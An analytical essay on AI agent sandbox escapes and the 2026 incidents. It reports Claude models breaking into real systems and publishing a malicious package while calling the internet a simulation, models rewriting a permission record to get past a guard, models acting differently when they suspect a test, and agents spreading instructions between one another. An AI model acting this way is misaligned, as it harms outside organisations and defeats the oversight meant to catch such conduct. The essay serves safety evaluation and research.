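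The number of runs matters as much as the skill of each agent. Suppose a sandbox has one obscure flaw, and an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it in each run. A small test would probably miss the flaw, but over 100,000 runs the chance that at least one agent finds it is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰˒⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.995%. If the agents can leave notes for one another, as OpenAI's did, the others can then use the flaw without finding it themselves.

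A breach can result from both an ordinary engineering failure and the agents' capabilities. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, takes roughly this position. It argues that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, but that securing AI agents remains an unsolved problem and will need continuing investment as the agents improve. Its writers expect extra money to do more good in securing agents than in alignment. They also admit that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

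The remaining disagreement is about future breaches. If carelessness is their main cause, they should become rare once developers adopt standard practice, but if capability is the main cause, they should continue through subtler flaws. The Hugging Face incident is a poor test of these predictions because OpenAI hadn't taken the standard precautions. The months since then are a better test, though still a short one. OpenAI tightened its isolation in August, but a research model found a configuration error in September. OpenAI's agents then found several more ways out before the company restarted training.

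That record suggests to me that good engineering could have prevented most of the harm in 2026, but that developers will have to redo much of the work for each more capable model. They can at least test a sandbox by having the new model attack it first, as Anthropic now does. These tests can miss flaws, especially if the model doesn't try as hard in the test as it would later.

In a passage quoted by Willison, Green notes that OpenAI's agents were in separate sandboxes but still changed one another's behaviour by leaving instructions in a shared store of software. He imagines personal assistants doing the same through email, Slack or WhatsApp, a risk that this debate tends to overlook. Instructions that hijack one assistant and lead it to pass them on would amount to a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. OpenAI has evidence that models will pass on such instructions,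 although Green knows of no case outside a test.

Suppose an office gives each of 50 employees an assistant in its own well-built sandbox, and every assistant can read and send email. The sandboxes protect the 50 computers, but the assistants can still send messages to each other. The office could remove their email access, but it wanted the assistants largely for email.

### The pressure to widen access

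An agent on a computer with no network and no files would be fairly easy to contain, but almost nobody would pay for it. Developers also face pressure to give agents access during testing. A test in an empty environment is safer but may reveal little about how the model would behave around real people and companies, which is presumably why the UK testers left the connection open. After its incidents, Anthropic called for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism that internet access adds to a test against the risks.

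Anthropic says the economics of products strongly favor adopting agents, because failures have become less likely and not using an agent becomes expensive once it can do the work of a person or a whole team.

Suppose a company will accept an expected loss of $100 a day from its agent. If the agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a failure on a given day, the company can give it access to systems where a failure would cost $100,000. If better isolation cuts the chance to 1 in 10,000, the company can extend that access to systems where a failure would cost $1 million. The expected loss is still $100 a day, but the worst case is ten times as bad. The company also depends much more on its estimate of the probability, which the incidents of 2026 give it little reason to trust.

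A developer may not bear the whole loss when its agents cause damage. Hugging Face had to deal with an intrusion by another company's agents, and so did the organisations that Claude broke into. A developer that counts only its own losses will give its agents more access than it would if it had to pay for everyone's. AI as Normal Technology argues that the law should make AI companies liable for what their agents do, which would partly correct this incentive. Liability works less well when the damage is larger than a company could pay for.

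Alfonseca's theorem has some practical importance here. If a developer could build a filter that blocked exactly the harmful actions, the agent could have unlimited access with no tradeoff. Without such a filter, each useful permission allows some actions that nobody has checked, and the developer has to rely partly on what the agent is inclined to do.

### The case for not building it yet

If developers can neither contain a system nor correct it, they can still choose not to build it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose that governments make this choice together. They warn that a misaligned superintelligence could cause human extinction, and they also see dangers in misuse and conflict between states. Their agreement would halt dangerous advances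 in capability until development can go ahead without these risks, but people could keep using today's safe applications.

The agreement would limit the scale of training runs, track AI chips and prohibit some research. Its proposers believe this would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. They accept that the political will doesn't yet exist and that later advances could weaken the agreement.

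A failure of isolation is usually tolerable if the developer can repair the damage and try again, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. If a system is capable enough to stop people from regaining control, the developer might not get a second attempt. It would then need to know before building the system that its isolation would hold or that its disposition was safe. Nobody can currently show either for a superintelligence. Turchin thinks containment would fail, and Vermeer and Heitzenrater only hypothesize that it might succeed.

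One can accept all this and still oppose a halt now. The argument applies to systems that nobody can contain or correct, and many people think current models and the next few generations can still be contained or corrected. Carlsmith hopes that restricted early systems can do much of the research needed to make later ones safe. If so, halting too soon would give up the most promising source of help. AI as Normal Technology adds that the agents of 2026 attracted wide publicity while they were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done. On this view, developers will get warnings before a catastrophe and can respond to them.

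The warnings did come, but OpenAI's staff had one in May and the company didn't act on it properly until July. Supporters of a halt can reasonably say that a plan that depends on responding to warnings needs organisations that respond better. A halt has a similar weakness because it needs governments to cooperate far more closely than they do now, and a developer or country outside the agreement could build the system anyway. Turchin raises the same problem for isolation, since some developers may refuse to box their AI.

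Deciding in advance where to stop is also hard. Anthropic points out that companies test a model before release because they don't yet know what it can do. During these tests the model is already running, in a sandbox that people had to design before they knew how capable it would be. A developer who wants to stop before building a system it can't contain therefore has to leave a margin, and a wider one when abilities are rising quickly or the last model's abilities came as a surprise.

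## Whether behaviour in isolation reveals the disposition

If an agent's sandbox test records no violations, the agent may never have attempted one, or it may have tried and failed. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) describes an experiment that produced both results.

In each episode, an AI model worked for an organisation called Alpha and held a confidential file that needed specialist work. It could use a specialist inside Alpha or a more attractive one at another organisation, Beta. The file could go to Beta only with approval or after an authorised removal of sensitive material. Using Beta was worth 10 points, or 9 with approval, while keeping the work inside Alpha was worth 10, 8, 5 or 2, depending on the version. Four models, including GPT-4.1 Mini and DeepSeek V3.2, each went through 96 scenarios, for a total of 384 episodes per set of rules.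 An ordinary program carried out the models' actions and determined whether they broke the rule.

| Condition | Episodes with a prohibited attempt | Episodes with a violation | Jobs finished within the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed written rule, nothing to enforce it | 0 | 0 | 365 |
| Guard that checks the file's original permission | 51 | 0 | 367 |
| Guard that checks the file's current permission | 46 | 22 | 358 |

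Under the written rule, nothing would have stopped a model from sending the file to Beta, so the zero violations in the first row are evidence of what the models tend to do, but only for these models and this particular wording. A shorter version of the rule led to 27 violations, and adding the file's original permission to the detailed rule led to seven. If the models had a general tendency to respect confidential files, these changes should have mattered less.

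The observed rate of zero is also only an estimate. With no violations in *n* episodes, a common formula (the Wilson interval) puts the upper limit on the true rate at 3.84/(*n* + 3.84), which is 0.99% for 384 episodes. At that rate, a million runs would produce about 9,900 violations. The limit applies only to further episodes of the same kind, which were small, artificial tasks of at most six actions.

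The zero in the second row is evidence about the guard. The models made prohibited attempts in 51 episodes and the guard stopped them all, while the other 333 episodes didn't test it. The same formula with *n* = 51 gives a loose upper limit of 7% on the share of such episodes in which something gets through, but a developer can also read the guard's code. The zero provides no reassurance about the models, because many of the 51 episodes would probably have ended with the file at Beta if somebody had switched the guard off without telling them.

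The 51 attempts don't prove that the models had unsafe dispositions, either. Their instructions said that a guard would check every action and that they could choose another action after a refusal. A model could reasonably take this as permission to try an action and see whether the guard allowed it. In 44 of the 51 episodes, the model then finished the job in a permitted way. Abdullah X accepts that the conditions differ both in what the models were told and in what enforced the rule, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

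The third row gives more evidence about disposition. This guard relied on a record that the models could change, and all 22 violations happened because a model changed it. DeepSeek V3.2 committed 18 of them, Mistral Small 4 committed four, and the other two models committed none. In eight of the 32 episodes in which this guard blocked something, the model later broke the rule. Whether a model takes the permitted route or looks for a way around the guard after being blocked is better evidence of its disposition than the block itself. However, Abdullah X claims only that some models exploited the weakness without prompting, and says that calling it deception or a stable trait would require further evidence.

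### Two diagnoses of the same incidents

A log of attempts would have been enough to distinguish the first two conditions, but not to explain why the models made those attempts. Anthropic had to answer that question about its own models after the incidents of 2026, and it changed its answer within six weeks.

On 30 July, Anthropic judged the three incidents it then knew of to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a test). It had good reasons. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine and find hidden information. The prompts said there was no internet access and set no limits on where to search. Such exercises often include realistic details, so a real-looking target did not prove that anything was wrong. No model had pursued a goal of its own or set out to escape,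 and the newest of the three had stopped when it recognised that its target was real. Even then, Anthropic thought Claude Mythos 5, which had published a malicious software package, had gone further than it should have, whatever it believed.

On 31 August, Anthropic named two alignment issues alongside the security failure. In its full analysis on 9 September, it found *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and *recklessness*, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic did not consider either new, since it had reported milder forms in earlier models. It also said that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own words.

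In its *chain of thought*, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts, Mythos 5 repeatedly described the internet around it as a simulation. If this was the whole explanation for its behaviour, the model had made an honest mistake, and better information should have stopped it. Anthropic could test that prediction.

### Replaying a transcript with one thing changed

In a test called resampling, researchers cut off the transcript of a run shortly before the action they want to explain. They change one thing, such as a line in a command's output, then have the model continue from that point many times. A second model checks whether the action occurs in each continuation. If the action is as common after the edit as before, it probably didn't depend on what they changed. For continuations of several steps, another Claude model makes up the responses of the computers that the first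 one is trying to reach.

Anthropic first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet. It showed the outputs from the run, one at a time and without the surrounding story, to fresh copies of the model and asked whether each came from a real system. The copies judged 79% of them to be real. During the run itself, Mythos 5 had clearly described the evidence as real at only three points, about 1% of its actions. This comparison isn't quite fair, because nobody had asked the original that question. But the original usually expressed a view anyway, describing what it saw as part of the simulation at 72% of its actions and leaving the matter alone at only 27%.

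Anthropic also interrupted the run at many points to ask the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after Mythos 5 decided to publish the package, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of its answers. The share fell to around 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package at about action 1,400, even though evidence that the internet was real had kept accumulating. It then jumped to about 40% after the software condensed the record of the run to save space. The answers seem to have depended heavily on how much of the model's earlier reasoning was still in its context.

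The resampling started from two points, one where Mythos 5 was still exploring and one where it was about to commit to its plan. From the second point, signs that the internet was real raised the share of continuations in which the model said it was real or might be from about 11% to 88%. The model went ahead with the plan in about 45% of continuations with or without these signs. The evidence also made no significant difference to what it did from the earlier point. If Mythos 5 had been making an honest mistake, better information should have changed what it did as well as what it said.

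Complete indifference doesn't fit either. When Anthropic inserted a line stating that the machine was a live host on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued by the original route, though in 22% of cases it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead. The model seems to have treated the plan as acceptable unless it was certain of doing real harm. At one point it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. Few people would fire a gun at somebody if there were a 5% chance that it was loaded. Asked why it was going ahead, Mythos 5 lowered the figure to 1–2% or less. Across the cases in which it had admitted some risk, it responded to the same question by withdrawing the admission 56% of the time and by stopping or scaling back only 7% of the time.

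In another experiment, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were within bounds. How well this worked depended on where it stood:

| Position of the reminder | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| Immediately before the decision | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

A tester who put the rule just before the tempting moment would have reported a largely obedient model. In ordinary use the rules usually come at the beginning, and this run went on for nearly 1,900 actions. Anthropic suspects that a model's own recent activity can outweigh an instruction, and it saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely. If so, a short test is likely to miss the problem. But replays that begin in the middle of a bad run exaggerate it, because they measure the model's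 tendency to continue bad behaviour more than its tendency to start it.

### Two models that went wrong differently

The other two models were in similar exercises with the same prompt about the internet, and a log of their actions would look much like Mythos 5's. But the replays suggest that quite different things were going on.

An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. It then investigated at length whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. Its reading of the evidence was also biased, but less so. It interpreted 31% of its observations in this period as signs of a real system, while a separate copy that saw them one by one interpreted 66% that way. When questioned later, it always admitted at least part of the bias.

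This was the model that had stopped by itself, which in July was one of the reasons for what Anthropic called "cautious optimism". When Anthropic replayed the run from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so its original decision to stop had been mostly luck. Anthropic doesn't know how much luck, because that depends on how closely the model's successive decisions were linked. If every further ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have stopped within 200 actions about 68% of the time (1 − 0.945²⁰). If a model that carried on once would carry on every time, it might never have stopped.

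The research model also gave up when it was given the option. Anthropic edited the instructions to let the model end a broken task without penalty if it gave a good reason, then replayed the run from the point where the model found its target gone. It abandoned the task within four turns every time. The original run offered no such option, so some of what looked like determination came from the test's design. The fourth incident is stronger evidence of this, though Anthropic has so far studied it less closely. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but the command failed because of a configuration error. The model tried seven more times before the run ended, and between attempts it broke into somebody else's system.

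When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.7 whether its target was a real company, it answered yes 89% of the time. It also answered 75% of the time that it was authorised to be there, apparently because it could reach the company from the exercise and the name matched. Further proof that the company was real had no effect, since the model had already recognised this. A notice on the company's system saying that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which the model touched the system from about 69% to 23%, and in most of those remaining cases it only read from the system. A direct note from the operator cut the share to zero.

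| Model | Its account during the run | Edit with little effect on its actions | Edit that stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet is simulated | Signs that the internet is real | A flat statement that the host is real (though it sometimes sought a simulated route) |
| Internal research model | The internet is a replica | The real company's name, which stopped it in only 5.5% of replays | A statement in its own reasoning that the company is real |
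| Claude Opus 4.7 | The company is real but part of the exercise | Further proof that the company is real | A note that access is prohibited |

To correct Opus 4.7, a developer would need to train it to check whose permission it had, which it did in its reasoning in only 1.5% of replays. Training it to recognise real systems would be redundant, because it already recognised them.

### How far to trust the analysis

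Anthropic lists several weaknesses in its methods, including that it relied on language models to grade most of the outputs and staff could not check them all by hand. It therefore has more confidence in comparisons between conditions, such as 11% against 88%, than in any single rate, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient will tend to distort both figures in a comparison in the same way.

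The models' answers about themselves changed with the wording of the question. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13% of its answers normally, and in 27% when the question was presented as a private note that operators would not read. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model plays down its concerns when talking to people. Neither figure is a direct measure of what the model believed.

Anthropic also used interpretability tools, which try to work out what a model's internal activity represents. One tool describes that activity in ordinary language. Mythos 5 referred explicitly to a simulation at 234 of its actions, and at 44 of these the tool's description indicated that the surroundings were real. This might mean that the model had doubts it didn't write down. But the tool's descriptions sometimes contain fabrications, and another tool can only score single words. For some of the model's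 answers to questions, the descriptions included the phrase "building a justification". Anthropic points out that a model writing out any argument, honest or not, is building a justification. It regards these findings as weak support at most.

Anthropic says it still trusts the chain of thought and the answers to follow-up questions more than the replays, because researchers have more experience interpreting the first two. Yet the chain of thought misled it in July, and the replays did most to change its mind. The replays seem to be better evidence here, at least where the effect is large, because they don't depend on the model's own account of its motives.

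All of this is Anthropic's account of its own models. The second diagnosis is less flattering than the first, which is a reason to believe it, and Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can examine it. METR is investigating the incidents independently. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR may publish on incidents without the company's approval, apart from limited redactions. METR's large report on Anthropic in November was about AI's part in the company's research and, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is separate from this investigation.

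### What a belief in simulation hides

Suppose a model behaves in one way when it takes its surroundings for a test and in another when it takes them for real. Let *q* be the share of runs that it takes for a test, *a* its rate of harmful actions in those runs and *b* its rate in the others. Its overall rate is then

*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*.

A developer measures this rate where *q* is high and wants to know it where *q* is low. With invented figures of 90% for *q* in testing and 5% in use, two models might look like this:

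| Model | *a* (takes it for a test) | *b* (takes it for real) | Harmful rate in testing | Harmful rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless when nothing seems to be at stake | 30% | 1% | 27.1% | 2.45% |
| Careful when someone seems to be watching | 1% | 10% | 1.9% | 9.55% |

Going by the test results, the developer would release the wrong one.

Both kinds of model are realistic. In the robot-control tests of *SayDo* (2026), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the other hazardous episodes. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, because some situations may both look more like tests and be easier to handle safely. In one episode, a model guessed that the test's designers might want it to refuse, but then decided that they probably wanted it to pour the liquid, and did so.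 More direct evidence comes from experiments cited in *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), in which removing a model's reasoning about being tested could increase its covert misbehaviour.

Mythos 5 is closer to the careless kind. In Anthropic's later simulated versions of the incidents, Claude models took severely harmful actions only in runs where they had concluded that something about the situation was fake. But Mythos 5 was on the real internet and took it for a simulation, so the reassuring first row of the table, where *q* falls to 5% once the model is in use, may not apply. If a model tends to conclude that a situation is fake whenever that would excuse its next step, *q* stays high outside the test and the 27.1% carries over. Anthropic thinks its models may lean towards that conclusion when they are uncertain, because so many of their training environments are simulations.

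A model's belief that it is in a simulation is a poor excuse for its behaviour and makes that behaviour hard to interpret. Harmful behaviour may not carry over to situations the model believes are real, and good behaviour may occur only because the model thinks it is being observed.

### How the UK AI Security Institute measures it

A model has *evaluation awareness* when it recognises or suspects that it is being tested. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) measured this in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* while testing whether four models would sabotage AI safety research. The models were GPT-5 and three versions of Claude, including an early copy of Claude Opus 4.5. Each played a research assistant inside an AI company, while another model wrote the users' messages and the results of the assistant's commands.

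Souly and colleagues measured two kinds of awareness of being tested. For *unprompted* awareness, they searched the models' reasoning and answers for any mention of being tested. For *prompted* awareness, they either showed a model two transcripts and asked which was more likely to come from a test, or questioned it at the end of a session about what had just happened.

They also wanted to know what makes a test recognisable. It might be the environment, such as a user who doesn't write like a person, or the task, since few people ask an assistant to make other AI models less inclined to preserve themselves. To separate the two, they collected records of their own institute's everyday use of Claude Code, had a model summarise the tasks, and ran the same tasks again in the simulation. Any difference between a record and its rerun must then come from the environment, or from the model used,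 since all the real records came from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

On these everyday tasks, the models could hardly tell simulation from reality. Most did worse than chance when choosing between two transcripts, and the best, the early Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. They found the sabotage scenarios much easier to spot, often because the stakes were so high. The institute had therefore largely made the environment realistic enough for these models, but the sabotage tasks still looked like tests. Souly and colleagues point out that this would matter less if real users also set such tasks, since the model would then be equally suspicious in real use.

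The early Opus 4.5 mentioned testing in 17.1% of cases when it could reason first, against 36.3% for the older Sonnet 4.5, yet it was slightly better at identifying tests when asked. A developer who counted only the mentions would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested. GPT-5 never mentioned testing, but the institute couldn't see its reasoning. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, likewise warns that a model that doesn't mention a test may still be aware of one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that six open-weight models all distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones somewhere in their internal activity.

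The institute found no sabotage by any of the four models. Human reviewers checked a sample of the cases that an automated grader had flagged and judged them all false alarms. Nothing physically prevented the models from sabotaging the work, so the result resembles the zero under Abdullah X's written rule. But Souly and colleagues say they might not catch a model that sabotages research only when it is very confident of getting away with it, and a model that suspects it is being tested has good reason to doubt that it would.

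Newer models are better at spotting tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), which has two co-authors from the institute, gave twelve models 746 transcripts from tests and real use. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. These scores measure how well a model can tell tests from real use when asked. They don't show whether it would do so unprompted or act on its conclusion, and they are accurate only if it answers honestly.

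Developers can respond by making tests more like real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that simulated deployments of GPT-5.2 produced signs of evaluation awareness at rates within 2.6 times those in actual use, much closer than conventional alignment tests came. This should help with a model that behaves better when it thinks it is being watched. It helps less with a model like Mythos 5, which thinks harm is acceptable in a simulation. If such a model cannot tell tests from real use, it will have more occasions to cause real harm in the belief that it is being tested. A developer would want a model that behaves acceptably without first having to work out whether it is in a test.

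### The reply that a sealed environment would have been enough

A defender of isolation can argue that there is no need to infer the models' dispositions from their behaviour. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, and if that had been true, nobody would have been harmed, whatever the models were inclined to do. Anthropic also believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been cut off as intended.

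The reply is right about how to prevent these particular incidents, and it was reasonable for Anthropic to secure its test environments first and investigate motives afterwards. But the harm had two causes, an open connection and a model disposed to use it as it did, and removing either would have prevented it.

Closing the connection alone would have largely hidden the model's willingness to publish a malicious package. Anthropic's audits before release had not detected misalignment this severe, and it had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within bounds. Anthropic isn't sure that publishing the package was the wrong answer to the exercise. In a sealed environment with an imitation package registry, the same steps might have counted as evidence of skill. Anthropic has since searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access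 and found no other incident as serious. That is reassuring about breaches, but it doesn't show how many models in properly sealed tests would have done the same thing with an open connection.

How much this matters depends on where the model will be used. If it will never leave a sealed environment, the reply is close to decisive. But Anthropic sells its models to people who deliberately connect them to the internet, as the UK institute's testers did in the incident they reported. Anthropic thinks similar model behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out an attack, and expects the safeguards on its released models to help. It still holds that Claude should behave well when the other layers of protection fail.

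The incidents gave Anthropic information that its sealed tests had not, but they harmed organisations that had never agreed to take part. Anthropic now tries to get the same information safely by testing models on a realistic imitation of the internet, with tasks whose only solution is one the model is not allowed to use. A model that concludes this internet is fake is correct, so Anthropic still has to infer what the model would do if it mistook the real internet for a fake one.

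## Whether training can remove the disposition

Anthropic's newest models misuse a hole in their sandbox much less often than Claude Mythos 5, one of the models behind the incidents of summer 2026. Training is probably part of the reason. But a model could score just as well if its training had taught it to behave well only in situations that resemble tests.

The comparison comes from *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026), which two Anthropic researchers published in November. In the Siren test, they gave Claude models routine work in deliberately weakened sandboxes and left something outside them that would help the models finish the work.

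### A way out and a reason to use it

Siren has 26 sandboxes, ranging from light separation to full virtual machines. Each has a configuration error or a publicly known flaw, according to Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026). The researchers chose weaknesses that are easy to find because they wanted to measure a model's willingness to escape rather than its skill at escaping. Each weak sandbox is inside a second one that is sealed off from the outside world, so a model that escapes the first can't do any real damage.

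Kaviani told Wired that willingness matters because developers can't count on patching every flaw before a model finds it. She expects models to keep getting better at finding unknown flaws.

The tasks are ordinary system maintenance, and some cannot be finished from inside the sandbox. A lure is placed outside it, such as an important file, a login credential or an imitation of a web service. The accompanying texts add temptation through requests to search thoroughly, emphasis on the stakes or a sense of urgency, but none gives the model permission to leave. Claude generated and tested these texts, and AI judges discarded any that were unrealistic or authorised leaving. This process produced more than 1,700 scenarios.

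O'Rahilly and Kaviani measure three behaviors. If a model is asked to repair a backup job that has stopped running and it lists the folders on the machine hosting its sandbox, it has *reached outside*, even if it does nothing more. If it reads a settings file there to learn the backup schedule, it has also *used* what it found. If it logs in with an administrator's password from the file, it has probably gone beyond any reasonable reading of its task, which the researchers call *misaligned use*.

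Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 reached outside in 21–32% of scenarios, but their rates of misaligned use were only 0.6–1.6%, compared with 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5.

Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* describes a typical case in which the model reads a credential outside the sandbox and runs a command with it, convinced that its task allows this. The researchers take this as a sign that the model puts its task ahead of safety, which is close to the recklessness Anthropic found in the summer's incidents.

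The higher figure, for reaching outside the sandbox, is harder to interpret. HeadTopics' *Anthropicが「わざとセキュリティの甘いサンドボックスにAIを配置して行動を観察する」というセキュリティ評価手法「Siren」について解説*, a Japanese report on the test, suggests that wording about searching widely may have led models to look there. An agent that looks in the wrong place because someone told it to look everywhere has shown poor judgement but little sign of malice. This behaviour would still be a problem for a company that relies on the sandbox to keep the agent away from confidential files.

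Anthropic says these rates don't estimate how often its models would do such things in real use. The scenarios are designed to elicit this behavior, and the models ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its products.

Anthropic hasn't fully explained the improvement either. It credits part of the drop to training that discourages models from crossing boundaries, but says this isn't enough to account for Mythos 5.2's result. O'Rahilly was a little more confident, telling Wired that the added training, which included supervised examples and some RL, could be a main reason (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue*, 2026).

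Clubic reports that Mythos 5.2's use of outside resources fell during RL. This is better evidence that training had an effect than a comparison between finished models, which differ in many ways. But it doesn't show which part of the training caused the drop, so Anthropic can't be sure that repeating the same additions would work on its next model.

### How much suspicion could explain

The newer models were also more likely to suspect they were being tested. The four recent models raised the possibility in their reasoning in 43% to 67% of scenarios, with Sonnet 5.5 at the top of that range, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older models. Anthropic doesn't know whether suspicion makes the models more careful or whether training produced both the suspicion and the care.

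There is a limit to how much the suspicion could explain. At worst, Sonnet 5.5 never misuses anything when it suspects a test, and all its misaligned use, at most 1.6% of the total, falls in the 33% of scenarios where it didn't mention one. Its rate in those scenarios would then be at most 1.6/33, or just under 5%, which is still far below Mythos 5's overall rate of 25.8%.

If Sonnet 5.5 behaved as badly as Mythos 5 whenever it didn't suspect a test, it could have been unsuspecting in only about 6% of scenarios (1.6/25.8). It would then have silently suspected a test in about four-fifths of the scenarios where it didn't mention one. This is possible, since the UK AI Security Institute found that models sometimes recognise tests without saying so, but silent suspicion would have to be very common to explain the whole improvement.

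O'Rahilly said that other experiments suggest Claude may respect limits better when it believes a situation is real, according to *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026). If so, the newer models' frequent suspicion that the situation was not real would have raised their rate of misuse in Siren, and training would have been more effective than the figures suggest. This is only partly reassuring, because Mythos 5 did its damage on the real internet while describing it as a simulation.

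### Telling a model the rules

O'Rahilly and Kaviani also tried to reduce the rates without further training. They added a description of the sandbox and six rules to the models' instructions. Among other things, the rules forbid the model to read files on the host machine outside its workspace or use credentials unrelated to its task. They also require the model to stop and tell someone if the task needs access it doesn't have.

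In other runs, they gave the models a tool for reporting flaws in the sandbox to the people who manage it. Another tool let a model see whether a different model had already reported the flaw.

| Addition | Result |
|---|---|
| Description of the sandbox and six rules | Models reached outside 68–96% less often |
| Tool for reporting a flaw | Rate of reaching outside fell by 7–33 percentage points |
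| Reporting tool and a view of earlier reports | Recent models reached outside in 1.1–10% of scenarios |
| Rules, tools and a filter that checks commands | Misaligned use fell to 0% for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5 |

The written rules worked much better in Siren than the safety instructions did in ControlBench, perhaps because ControlBench's instructions conflicted with the user's disguised harmful requests. In Siren, the user wanted some maintenance done and hadn't said where the model could go, so the rules mostly supplied that missing information.

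The reporting tool probably helped by giving the model something useful to do when it was stuck. Similarly, Anthropic's internal research model abandoned its broken exercise in every replay once the instructions allowed it to stop without penalty. Models seem to cross some boundaries because the task has no acceptable way to end.

The last row of the table is the least informative about the models, because the filter can stop a misuse that the model still attempts. The researchers had also tuned the filter on the same scenarios, so it may do worse on new ones. Clubic also reports that two models completed about nine percentage points fewer of the tasks that could be done without leaving the sandbox.

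None of these additions changed the models' weights. A model that reaches outside in 25% of scenarios without the rules and 2% with them has both tendencies, and which one appears depends on whether the rules are in the text. If 10% of a developer's customers left the rules out, the overall rate would be 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 25%, or 4.3%, and those customers would account for more than half of it. If the developer could train the model down to 2% without any rules, the low rate wouldn't depend on customers including them.

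A rule can also lose its force during a long task, as the reminder did in the replays of Mythos 5's run.

How well a model responds to rules is itself a disposition, though, and it differs between models. With the same six rules, the recent models reached outside in about 2% of scenarios or fewer, while Mythos 5 still did so in nearly a quarter. Whatever changed between the models seems to have made the newer ones better at following a stated limit. As long as someone states the limit, that is most of what a developer needs for many products.

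### Repeating the summer's incident

Siren uses routine maintenance tasks, but the summer's incidents happened in exercises where the model's task was to attack something. Anthropic built separate simulations for its September assessment of those incidents. One was a misconfigured hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated limits. Others had tasks that a model couldn't complete without probing or breaking its sandbox, and one included parts of the attack on Hugging Face.

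In the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic calls that lower rate concerning but is unsure how much weight to give it, because the models acted this way only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

Mythos 5.1 has a rate of about 30% in one test and 12.7% in the other, compared with about 80% and 25.8% for Mythos 5. The two tests count different things, so the gaps don't mean much on their own. But Mythos 5.1 has the lower rate in both, which suggests that it is somewhat better behaved and hasn't just learned the answers to one test. Siren's rates of 0.6–1.6% don't show that the newest models would be nearly harmless in a hacking exercise, where the instructions push them much harder.

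Anthropic also looked for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning in production models and training data going back to the Claude 4 series, but found no single root cause. Some transcripts from RL contained biased reasoning, but it didn't become more common as training went on, which it should have if the environments had been rewarding it directly.

Anthropic found that adding more alignment training environments to RL reduced biased reasoning on a held-out test, meaning one kept out of the training. This was an experiment, unlike the comparison between Mythos 5 and its successors, because Anthropic deliberately changed the training and measured the result. Anthropic thinks the added environments may explain some of the improvement in its recent production models. Of those models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rates of biased reasoning on the same test.

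Anthropic reports similar results from three kinds of training: artificial documents consistent with Claude's constitution (the text that sets out how Claude should behave), examples of good answers to difficult questions, and a varied set of RL environments. Each lowered misalignment on honeypot tests, which tempt a model to misbehave, even though the tests were unlike the training data. Most of this work used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, whose initial training came before Anthropic published the test scenarios. These models therefore couldn't have read about the scenarios, as models increasingly can with well-known tests.

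Anthropic has a treatment that partly works, but not the approximate diagnosis that Bowman's plan calls for. A developer who doesn't know the cause can judge the treatment only by its results, and needs a wider range of tests to be sure the fault hasn't just moved elsewhere.

### Training against scheming

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, tried to train two OpenAI models not to scheme. *Scheming* means pursuing an unwanted goal while hiding it from people. Nobody can observe scheming directly, so the researchers measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task.

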